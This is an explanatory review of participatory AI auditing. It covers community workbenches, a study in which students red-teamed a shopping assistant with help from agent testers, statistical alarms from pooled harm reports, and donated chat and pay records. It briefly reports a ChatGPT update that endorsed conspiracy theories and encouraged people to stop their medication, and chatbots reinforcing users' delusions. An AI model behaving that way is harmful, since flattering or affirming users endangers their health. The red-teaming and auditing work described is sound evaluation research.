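A statistician could have suggested this in a few minutes, but would still have lacked some of the necessary data. Participants wanted to use income or employment status to identify patients with poor access, but SPARRA doesn't use this information and its underlying data doesn't include it. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that developers may have to collect more data before anyone can check for some harms. That could mean asking patients for sensitive information about their finances, which some might reasonably refuse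 to give.

The project's larger study, *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026), covers both programs and involved 17 people, including patient representatives, teachers and parents. It comes from the same series of workshops and may include some of the same participants, so it is not independent confirmation. It found that participants could identify the programs' effects but needed help with measurement. Some of the effects they named were missing from existing lists of AI risks.

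The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) adds that participants found measuring effects daunting, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures. The researchers initially focused on harms, but participants insisted on recording benefits too. Participants also found the choice between pass and fail too limiting, and suggested a third option for effects that don't fit either. For example, a high SPARRA score might get a patient help sooner but also frighten them.

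The participants wanted a third option, but the workbench, as the university described it at its release, gives only a pass or a fail. A simple grade is easier for an organisation to act on, and a third option could become a way of avoiding hard decisions. But if a participant thinks a program helps some patients and harms others, a forced pass or fail leaves out what the organisation most needs to learn. It would be better to keep the grade and record the reason for it.

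When the SPARRA participants listed who should carry out audits, they mostly named outside auditors. The workbench instead puts the organisation itself in charge. This makes it easier to get access to the system, but participants will find it harder to know whether anyone will act on what they say.

The project is also working on guidance for participants who know very little about a system. O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025), in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, present a clickable diagram in which the auditor first indicates whether the system makes predictions or generates content, and then how much of it they can inspect. The diagram includes different suggested steps for each case and explanations of technical terms. O'Hara and colleagues use the neutral word "event" instead of "harm", partly because people disagree about what is harmful. They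 had not yet tested the diagram across different fields.

Other research suggests that people can define measures if they have something concrete to work with. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants considered a credit-rating program. They first described fairness in their own words and then used an interactive prototype to turn their ideas into numerical criteria. Looking at the information the program used helped them work out what they thought was fair. Some of their criteria concerned who got which rating, and others how the program reached it. The SPARRA participants had to start from a harm and invent a measure for it, which is probably harder. A precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing, as comparing average SPARRA scores would have done.

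### Human-Agent Audit Collaboration

All these tools leave people with a lot of work. A company could instead have one language model test another and score its answers, but Park and colleagues warn that automated testers overlook harms specific to a field and may share the blind spots of the models they test. Their Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC) divides the work between people and AI agents, here meaning programs that each use a language model to perform one task.

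| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of a test | An agent suggests three; the user can take one, edit it or write their own |
| Read the answer and decide what to do next | The user alone |
| Identify possible failures | An agent called the Detector flags them; the user confirms or dismisses each one |
| Write the report | An agent drafts it; the user edits and submits it |
| Group the reports | An agent alone |
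| Decide which findings matter | The company's staff alone |

Park and colleagues, three of whom work at eBay, worked out this division in 15 meetings with practitioners over four months. They tried it on a shopping assistant they had built for the purpose. The users looked for eight types of failure, including bias, invented facts, mishandling of personal data and overconfidence. An assistant is overconfident if, for instance, it tells a customer without any basis that a charger will power their laptop.

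In February 2026, 71 students on a university course spent 12 minutes auditing the assistant with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents first, so practice should not favour either condition. Most had never done red-teaming. A test counted as successful if the student judged that it had exposed a failure.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tests sent | 248 | 310 |
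| Successful tests | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Tests rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average success rate more than tripled, and the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way.

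The agents also helped individual students try more kinds of test, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. They made little difference to the types of failure each student looked for. As a group, the students had covered every kind of test and every type of failure without help. The agents would therefore be more useful to a company with five volunteers than to one with 500.

Better tests may not account for the whole increase in success. The students judged their own results, and with the agents they could see the Detector's opinion before they finished, so they may have marked as failures some answers they would have accepted on their own. Even the tests that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they were not). Students may have learned from the agents' suggestions, as several of them said, or become more inclined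 to see failures. Park and colleagues suggest asking experts to judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents, which would separate the two explanations.

### When users accept the agents' judgement

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted tests. In 96% of those, the student recorded the same type of failure as the Detector, and in 81% the same severity. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of auditing with the agents, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

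From these figures, students seem to have often gone along with the agents, but they may not have accepted everything. They recorded only 51 assisted tests as successful, so at least 224 of the 275 flagged tests had no recorded success. Some students complained that the Detector flagged harmless answers. Students may have left its labels in place while rejecting its conclusion, or had a stricter idea of success.

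A company has to read the reports carefully. Students rated 133 agent-assisted tests high or critical in severity, at least 82 more than they judged successful. There was a smaller mismatch without the agents too, so some students may have rated how bad the harm would have been if the test had worked. Staff who only counted the high-severity reports would think the assistant was much more dangerous than the students did.

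The suggested tests influenced students in a different way. Twenty-four said the suggestions helped them think of things they would not have tried, while ten thought their own ideas were better. Six said they got stuck on the kind of test the agent had proposed. Still, users have to decide whether to follow a suggestion and how to interpret the answer, whereas they only have to approve a finished verdict or report. Approving is much quicker than thinking, which matters when users have only 12 minutes. The designers could ask users to record their own verdict before they see the Detector's. This would slow the audit down, but it would show where people and the software disagree.

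The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, a Google model that is now old. A newer model might give better suggestions. But when the same model is both tester and target, the two may share blind spots, as Park and colleagues warn. The experiment could not have revealed these, because nobody planted failures in the assistant or had independent experts check it for failures.

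The study also provides little evidence about what users know that experts do not. The students chose from a fixed list of failures and had no particular connection to the people a bad recommendation might hurt. A person with diabetes might notice dangerous food advice that both the students and the Detector would miss. That person might also be more willing to overrule the software, but the experiment didn't test this.

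### What practitioners need from the results

Park and colleagues then showed the students' reports to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. An agent had grouped the reports by type of test, type of failure and product. The practitioners could open any group to see the original conversations, including the unsuccessful tests, and could see both opinions where a student and the Detector disagreed.

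The four practitioners looked for different things. One began with the most common failure, and another put severity before frequency. A third would escalate privacy, fairness and policy problems even if they were rare. The fourth started with bias and safety, and asked who had taken part in the audit. Four people from one industry cannot represent the profession, but they show that the response to a user's report may depend on who reads it.

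They also wanted to repeat a successful test after engineers had changed the assistant. This requires the whole conversation and the user's reason for considering the answer a failure, which a summary of the findings would leave out. The agents also need checking. One practitioner said that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", and others asked how recently the suggestions had been updated and whether they were becoming repetitive. Park and colleagues recommend recording which version of each agent took part in an audit. If users report fewer failures the second time, the shopping assistant may have improved, or somebody may have changed the Detector.

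## Evidence pooled from many people's reports and records

A company can dismiss one bad experience as a mistake more easily than it can dismiss a thousand complaints. But even a thousand complaints prove little until someone works out how many people used the system and which of them tend to complain. People can also share records of what a system did, such as chats or pay statements, which may reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time.

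### Aggregated individual reporting

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that this problem was well suited to social media, because it affected all kinds of users and made for funny or alarming posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have fed someone's delusions, but those accounts did not lead to such a quick response.

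Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a more dependable system, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience with it. An administrator pools the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns lead to action. Existing AI incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect news stories about many different AI systems.

Pooling the reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from studying the complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, is meant to detect side effects that people report unusually often, and it has detected several.

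The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. A developer such as OpenAI could withdraw a faulty model itself, while an outside non-profit would have to rely on publicity or a lawsuit. In one hospital system, clinicians send in comments on an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. Researchers grouped the comments and found types of error that might endanger patients. The hospital cannot repair the program, but it can warn its staff and press the supplier to fix it.

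### From reports to a rate of harm

Suppose 10,000 people use a service, and 1,000 of them (10%) belong to group A. The administrator receives 100 reports of harm, 30 of them from group A. Per head, its members report much more often than other users:

(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (70 ÷ 9,000) ≈ 3.86

This doesn't mean that harm is 3.86 times as common in group A, because its members may be more likely to report a harm when it happens. If every report is true, the number of reports per head is the rate of harm multiplied by the share of harms that people report. To compare the rates of harm, the administrator therefore has to divide 3.86 by the difference in willingness to report:

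| Group A's likelihood of reporting a given harm, compared with others | How common the harm is in group A, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 7.71 times |
| Equally likely | 3.86 times |
| Twice as likely | 1.93 times |
| Four times as likely | 0.96 times |

In the last row, group A suffers slightly less harm than everyone else, even though it files 30% of the reports. The reports are the same in every row, so the administrator could not work out which row is correct by collecting more of them.

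The administrator doesn't need an exact reporting rate, though. If group A's members are at most three times as likely as others to report a harm, the harm must be at least 1.29 times as common in group A. The administrator could find such a limit by asking a random sample of users whether the system had harmed them and whether they had reported it.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, put this reasoning into a formal test. They compare a group with the average for all users, including the group itself, so group A's 30% of reports and 10% of users give a ratio of 3.0 instead of 3.86. They then set a limit on how far reporting can vary:

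harm in the group ÷ average harm ≥ β ÷ b

Here β is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. The limit, b, is the largest factor by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harms can exceed the average ratio. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's members suffer the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. The ratio includes false reports, so b also has to allow for a group that files more of them.

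The administrator also has to know each group's share of all users. A bank can look this up for its loan applicants, but an outsider collecting reports about a chatbot may not know who uses it.

### When to raise an alarm

For each group, Dai, Gradu and colleagues test the hypothesis that the group's share of reports is at most β times its share of users, and raise an alarm when the reports are strong enough evidence against it. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because an administrator who repeated it after every report, for dozens of groups, would eventually get a false alarm.

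One of their solutions works like a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from group A. With β set at 2, the hypothesis allows group A up to 20% of the reports. In a simplified version, the gambler's money changes like this:

- If the report comes from group A, multiply the money by 1.4.
- If it comes from anyone else, multiply the money by 0.9.

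If group A's true share is 20%, the gambler breaks even on average, since 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the share is lower, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting continues. So if an administrator watches ten groups and raises an alarm when any of the ten bets has grown a hundredfold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

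If 30% of the reports keep coming from group A, the gambler reaches $100 after about 170 reports. The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as it goes. Another version, which counts each group's reports and requires a safety margin, would need nearly 500 reports here.

The 10% limit applies only to mistakes about a group's share of the reports. If group A's members are just quicker to complain, the group's share of reports really is high, so the alarm will be statistically correct but misleading about harm.

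### Tests on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first applied the test to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and went through the reports in the order they had arrived. With β at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk.

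The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that an administrator could have known too, because doctors had already published cases in early 2021. VAERS also receives reports from health professionals and manufacturers, who are legally required to send them, so its data may be better than data from a public appeal.

The second test used real US mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated reports, because the applicants had no such reporting system. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. Such a refusal doesn't prove that the lender was wrong, but an earlier investigation by The Markup had found racial disparities among such applicants. Dai, Gradu and colleagues simulated three patterns of reporting and ran each 100 times with the reports in a random order. The table gives the average number of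 reports before the betting test raised its first alarm.

| Who reports a refusal | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 |

The groups it flagged first at the lower setting suffered the harm about 1.7 times as often as average, whichever pattern of reporting applied. A higher β guards against bigger differences in reporting but can require many times more reports, so a small lender might never trigger an alarm.

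A faster version of the counting test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and reports mostly from applicants with poor finances, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged suffered the harm at only 1.05 times the average rate. An administrator who acted on such an alarm could spend months investigating a very small disparity.

### Donated browsing and chat records

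People can't report problems they don't notice, but auditors can look for these problems in records that volunteers donate. These records also show what a system gave real people, which automated accounts can't show.

An early example is RegretsReporter, a browser extension that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used in 2020 and 2021 to study YouTube. The extension collected data and let volunteers report videos they regretted watching. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

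*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar extension for chatbots. Users share the full text of a conversation, write what they were trying to do and how it went, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 US college students submitted 206 reports about ChatGPT, of which the researchers could analyse 194. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated one.

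Some 23.1% of the conversations had failed in some way, even though the average rating of 4.19 suggests satisfied users. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4, but noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Neither the rating nor the transcript would have revealed this. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest may therefore be counting people who are struggling to get an answer, although harder tasks probably also take longer.

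The 23.1% is the share of failures among conversations that students chose to submit after the researchers asked for ones worth reflecting on, so it is not ChatGPT's overall failure rate. For example, if ten of a student's 100 conversations fail and the student submits six failures and 20 successes, 23.1% of the submissions are failures, although the true rate is 10%. The true rate could also be higher than the reported one if students missed errors or kept embarrassing failures to themselves. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues suggest that future users could agree to let the extension also collect a random selection of their conversations, so that researchers could compare the failure rates in the submitted and random sets.

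Random collection would make the figures more reliable but intrude further on privacy. In the trial, the extension collected only what students chose to submit. They did not need an account and could delete a submission at any time. The researchers also told them not to submit sensitive conversations. This was sensible, but it meant the trial could reveal little about how ChatGPT responds to someone who confides in it about an illness or a violent partner. Such conversations may also contain details about other people, who have not agreed to donate anything.

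### Shipt workers and a new pay formula

Gig workers have a strong reason to pool their records, because an algorithm often decides their pay and each worker sees only their own pay. Shipt, a US grocery delivery company, used to pay workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it switched to an undisclosed formula. According to *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), by the campaign group Coworker.org, the company insisted that average pay was the same overall and slightly higher in some places.

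Workers who doubted this began sending screenshots of their pay to organisers, who typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the tool they built with the organisers to automate this. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software read the figures. In return, workers could ask how much of their income came from tips, or what they would have earned under the old formula. The tool received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. After removing errors and workers with fewer than ten orders, Calacci and Pentland analysed 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

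Because the old formula was public, they could work out what each order would have paid before the change. One worker received $14.00 for delivering $187.55 of groceries, but would have received $19.07 under the old formula ($5 + 0.075 × $187.55).

Average pay had risen slightly, as Shipt said. But 41% of the workers were earning less per order than they would have under the old formula, and half of those had lost at least 10%. The same workers tended to lose out week after week, so the losses did not look like random variation. Calacci and Pentland could not find out why. They had little information about the workers beyond their pay and location, and location did not explain the difference.

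The evidence is convincing for these workers because it compares what each order paid with what the same order would have paid before. It can't show how many of Shipt's roughly 200,000 workers lost money, because organisers recruited participants through online forums during a campaign against the new formula, and people whose pay had fallen had more reason to join. *Gig2Gether* (2025), which describes a later data-sharing tool for gig workers, criticises the Shipt project for collecting only pay figures, which leave out much of what workers struggle with.

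The workers depended on the researchers too. Only the researchers had full access to the data, and by the time they published, no workers' group had used the tool without a researcher's help.

### Uber drivers' records

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, obtained far more data by using people's legal right in the UK and the EU to demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made these requests on behalf of Uber drivers in the UK. The researchers analysed the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

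Drivers helped decide what to measure. One had asked a passenger about the fare and learned that she had paid £64, of which the driver received £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking. Drivers also objected to Uber's definition of working time, which starts when they accept a job and excludes waiting time. Between 2020 and 2024, they earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition but £15.98 if waiting counted as work, before fuel and other costs.

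Uber used to take a fixed 25% of each fare. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. Uber said its cut remained stable. The mean cut did stay at 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of the more expensive fares. The mean cut therefore understates Uber's share of total fares. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

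Adjusted for inflation, average hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

These figures show that pay fell, but not that dynamic pricing was the cause. More drivers may have been competing for the same passengers, as several drivers suspected. The Shipt researchers avoided this problem by recalculating the pay for each order. Binns and colleagues acknowledge it, and they also note that drivers who sign up for such a scheme may be unusually unhappy with Uber.

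Their claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. They trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips. But one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, so drivers' older knowledge may still have been useful. Uber also changed how it recorded fares in 2022, which may have affected the models.

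That change shows the main drawback of legal requests, since the company decides what its records contain. For about a year, the researchers could not calculate Uber's cut. Worker Info Exchange also often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get an answer to its requests. Because the records can reveal years of a driver's working life, its staff processed the raw files on a single laptop in its office and removed names before sharing any data with the researchers.

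FairFare, a similar project in the United States, pooled drivers' pay data and helped bring about a Colorado law requiring platforms to show drivers the fare before they accept a ride. But projects like these are often hard to sustain. Dai, Raji and colleagues note that UberCheats, a browser extension that earlier writers had praised, no longer exists.

### Chatbots that adapt to one person

Uber drivers could compare their pay because they were all paid in pounds. Comparison is harder when a chatbot remembers its users and adapts to them. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that the usual tests miss harms caused by this personalization. Auditors typically run matched tests on a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, but a real user may have months of history that affects the chatbot's responses.

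Cha also objects to treating a demographic group as if its members all agreed about what is harmful. One person may welcome a suggestion based on their culture that another finds insulting. People also change their minds. A user might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their own culture and later feel stereotyped by them. An auditor who tested one answer on one day would miss this problem.

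The argument is plausible, but Cha offers no new data on how often standard tests miss such harms. Auditors could partly answer the objection by simulating long conversations with memory switched on, though they would still have to guess how a real person would behave and feel after months of use.

Cha argues that letting the chatbot learn what upsets each user would be unfair, because chatbots already tend to suit people with mainstream Western views. Everyone else would have to correct the chatbot more often and reveal more about themselves to do so. She proposes instead letting users mark a response as harmful during the conversation, explain why if they wish, and see this affect later responses. They could also adopt or reject descriptions of harm that other users had written, so they wouldn't have to explain everything themselves. All of this would be voluntary, and people could refuse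 personalisation altogether.

This would give users more control, but it wouldn't remove the unequal burden. If a chatbot offends one user once in every 200 conversations and another once in every 20, the second has ten times as much to mark. Shared descriptions would help, but the people who write them will probably be those the chatbot has already hurt. Users may also have to reveal who they are to find descriptions by people with similar experiences. Cha recognises much of this. She says safety should not depend on users' work, and regards her proposals as a step towards giving communities control of these systems.

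Her remedy also covers only harms that people recognise and feel. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may enjoy the conversation and mark nothing, while their family can see that something is wrong. The reporting system that Dai, Raji and colleagues propose could accept a report from the family. Donated chats could show how the chatbot's answers changed over several months, but they would be among the most private records a person could be asked to share.

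A button for marking harmful responses is still worth having, because users currently have few ways to object. It would be a poor substitute for the company's own testing, since the people the company had served worst would do most of the work, and even paying them would not restore their privacy. The company could reduce that burden by applying what it learns from one person's objection to other users, without waiting for each of them to be hurt. It would have to do so cautiously because, as Cha points out, the next person may not object to the same thing.

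## Who takes part, how disagreement is counted and who decides

A company can invite hundreds of people to help audit its AI system and still miss a serious harm. It may not have invited the people who suffer from that harm, or the other participants may have outvoted them. If the harm is discovered, the company usually decides alone whether to do anything about it.

### Whom companies involve

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, mainly about one particular system each. The questions covered development in general, not only auditing. Among outside groups, respondents most often involved typical end users (58%), followed by experts in the relevant field (23%). Although 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% involved such people. For the general public, 28% said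 the system affected them and 4% involved them.

The survey's "non-users" would include decision subjects such as rejected job applicants. Of the 42 respondents who said their system affected non-users, only six (14%) had involved any, compared with eight (9%) of the other 88. The difference could easily be due to chance. Knowing that a system affected non-users apparently did little to make respondents involve them.

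Kallina and colleagues attribute the choice of whom to involve to commercial priorities. An employer may stop paying for a hiring program that its recruiters dislike, but rejected applicants are not customers. When asked who decides whom to involve, 44% of respondents named the developers, 35% senior executives, 35% the company's lawyers and only 14% someone responsible for ethics.

Most respondents came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. About 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who already cared about the subject. If so, the rest of the industry may involve stakeholders less than these respondents do.

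Some companies want to reach more people but don't know how. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* draws on interviews with 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had tried involving users in audits. One team tried to list the groups it needed for an audit of image search, but gave up once it considered combinations of identities. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or existing customers. Another practitioner wanted to test language software with marginalised communities, but the company's data scientists would not approve a study without large-scale evidence of a problem, and there was none because nobody had studied those communities.

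### Reaching decision subjects

The deployer is in the best position to reach decision subjects. An employer, for example, has the email address of every applicant it rejected and could invite a random sample of them to take part. Outside auditors have no such list, and the employer would have good privacy reasons not to share it.

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers and reviewed how 37 AI projects recruited participants. The projects mostly recruited people who would use a system or who supplied or labelled its data, and usually reached them through organisations. Approaching strangers was less reliable, and one interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Another interviewee said that researchers have to deal with the consequences of whatever their university has done to a community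 in the past.

The Eticas Foundation works through groups already trusted by the people an AI system makes decisions about. It audited Azul, a tool that sets life insurance prices by scanning a customer's face to estimate age, smoking status and body mass index. Cedown Jerez, a group that supports people with Down's syndrome, helped recruit testers. To audit RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, Eticas worked with Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights. Eticas also wanted to know whether ride-hailing apps treat Roma neighbourhoods worse. Official records don't show where many of these settlements are, but Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma support organisation, had its own map.

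This approach reaches people a survey company would probably never find. But prisoners who have no contact with a rights group are less likely to hear about the audit, and may have had different experiences from those who do. For this reason, one researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues approached strangers, although people in the researcher's own network would have been more likely to agree. Another left out a whole group because the extra approvals might have added years to the study, but later thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That view is reasonable if the aim is to discover harms rather than count them.

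### When a majority hides a harm

Suppose 100 people judge whether a social media post is harmful. Ten of them belong to the group the post targets, and eight of those ten object to it. Of the other 90, five object.

share of everyone who objects = (8 + 5) ÷ 100 = 13%

share of the targeted group who object = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

An auditor who goes by majority vote would record the post as harmless even if all ten members of the group objected. One practitioner in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* said that ordinary crowdsourcing excludes a person who always disagrees with everyone else. In an audit, that person may be the only one who noticed the problem.

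Most research on how to count disagreement concerns the labels people give to training data, but auditors who pool users' judgements face the same problem. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of that research, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different groups judge whether content is safe. For most groups, it found rules that identified content that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe.

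The simplest remedy is to report each group separately. In the example, the auditor would publish 80% for the targeted group and 6% for everyone else. But with only ten people in the targeted group, its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than 90%, so the auditor should recruit more people from the group than its share of the population would suggest. The auditor also has to know who belongs to the group, and all 12 practitioners said that privacy and legal concerns made this hard to find out.

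Another option is to give the targeted group's votes more weight. If each of its members counts as *w* people, the share who object becomes:

(8*w* + 5) ÷ (10*w* + 90)

When *w* is 9, the two groups have equal total weight and the weighted share of objections is 43%, so the post still passes. The objectors win a majority only if each member of the targeted group counts for more than 13 other people.

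In *jury learning*, a program models how each rater would judge a post, and the auditor chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury. If members of each group voted as they did in the example, the results would be:

| How the auditor counts | Share who object | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 13% | Harmless |
| Equal weight for both groups | 43% | Harmless |
| Jury of eight from the targeted group and four others | 55% | Harmful |

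The auditor can get either verdict by changing the jury, so they should choose the jury before seeing the votes and publish their reason. There is sometimes a good reason to favour one group. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) gives the example of anti-Asian hate speech, where a model could put Asian raters' views first because the speech targets them and they are more likely to recognise it. Giving landlords extra votes in an audit of tenant-screening software would be harder to justify, although the software affects them too.

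An auditor can also report the disagreement instead of giving a single verdict. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes adding each under-represented group's own rules to those of the majority, so that content any group considers harmful gets a flag. This would flag the post in the example. But the added rules can only add flags, so they don't help a community that wants a moderation program to stop removing a slur it has reclaimed. A moderator must still decide whether to leave the post up or take it down, but publishing the disagreement shows them whose objection they would be overruling.

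### Disagreement within a group

Two of the ten people in the targeted group did not object, so reporting that "the group finds this post harmful" leaves them out. Educators who all teach in Hawai'i differ in cultural background, and people who share an ethnicity or a disability can also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, criticises comparisons between a targeted group and everyone else for assuming that all members of the group experience hate in the same way.

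The auditor could divide the group further. Suppose it has five women, who all object, and five men, three of whom object. The difference might matter, but each figure now depends on only five people, and further divisions would leave even fewer. Software can predict the missing opinions, but *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that when there is little data about a group, the predictions may reflect stereotypes of it.

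*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead sorts raters by how often they agree with one another, without using demographic information. This protects privacy and may reveal a minority opinion that nobody had thought to look for. However, the auditor can't tell whether the raters who share that opinion are the people a post targets or are just unusually strict. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested modelling every rater separately on a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, and found that this widened the gap in agreement on borderline cases, although it was meant to close that gap.

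People's reasons can be more informative than a finer division of their votes. Two people may both raise no objection to a slur, one because she uses it herself and the other because he didn't recognise it. Their votes are the same, but only hers is evidence that some members of the community accept the word.

### Why companies ask users and then do not act

The practitioners in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* turned to users partly because their fairness software produced only overall scores. These scores could not show why an output offended someone, and the practitioners needed to know that to fix it. One practitioner also said that users' bad experiences motivated business owners far more than numbers did. Yet all 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to convince managers and colleagues. When another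 practitioner couldn't say what percentage of users disliked a recommendation, a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive".

Six of the 12 worried about publicity. One had seen users look for the worst possible outputs and post them on social media without reporting them to the company. Another thought a user audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us".

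Eight practitioners said that companies listen to some users more than others. One said that if researchers from a major institute and one person from a community college both reported a problem, the business team would have to put the institute first. Another said that business teams sometimes ignored findings from people outside a product's target audience. So even when an audit recruits people the company usually overlooks, the company can discount what they say for the same reason.

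Privacy was a more defensible concern. A participant might upload someone else's photograph as evidence, or might not want other participants to know their race. One practitioner's company also feared that competitors would learn too much about its model. That is a reason to limit what participants can see, though the company can still take their findings into account.

The practitioners all worked in the United States, mostly for large companies, and were keen on involving users. Their managers might describe the same decisions differently. But Kallina and colleagues heard similar accounts in ten interviews, mostly in Europe. One interviewee, who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, said management would do "a bit" if bad press affected the company's numbers.

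### Unpaid and distressing work

People who help audit a product are doing work for the company that sells it, and Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that companies should recognise it as work. All 12 practitioners said they already paid participants, but they found it harder to set a fair rate when people explored a system freely than when they completed fixed tasks. Paying for each problem found would encourage false alarms, and paying for "quality" would let the company reward the findings it liked. An hourly rate avoids both problems, although some people may do very little.

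Pay seems to help with recruitment. One researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues recommended mentioning pay early when approaching strangers. Community organisations need money too, because their staff spend time finding and supporting participants. But this is advice from experience, and nobody in either study compared paid and unpaid audits to see which found more problems.

Auditing can be upsetting even when it is paid. The people best able to recognise a racist or homophobic output are often the people it insults, so an audit may ask them to look for more material that hurts them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* compares them to content moderators, who can suffer lasting psychological harm. Companies could at least warn participants, let them stop without losing pay, and reuse earlier findings so that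 a community doesn't have to prove the same harm for every new product. Software that predicts a person's ratings, such as IndieLabel, could also reduce how much participants have to read, but it is least reliable for people from small communities.

### Participation as decoration

A company can also consult people mainly to look responsible, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises the differences. People who label data or whose data trains a model are doing work, sometimes without having agreed to it. A one-off focus group is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a system.

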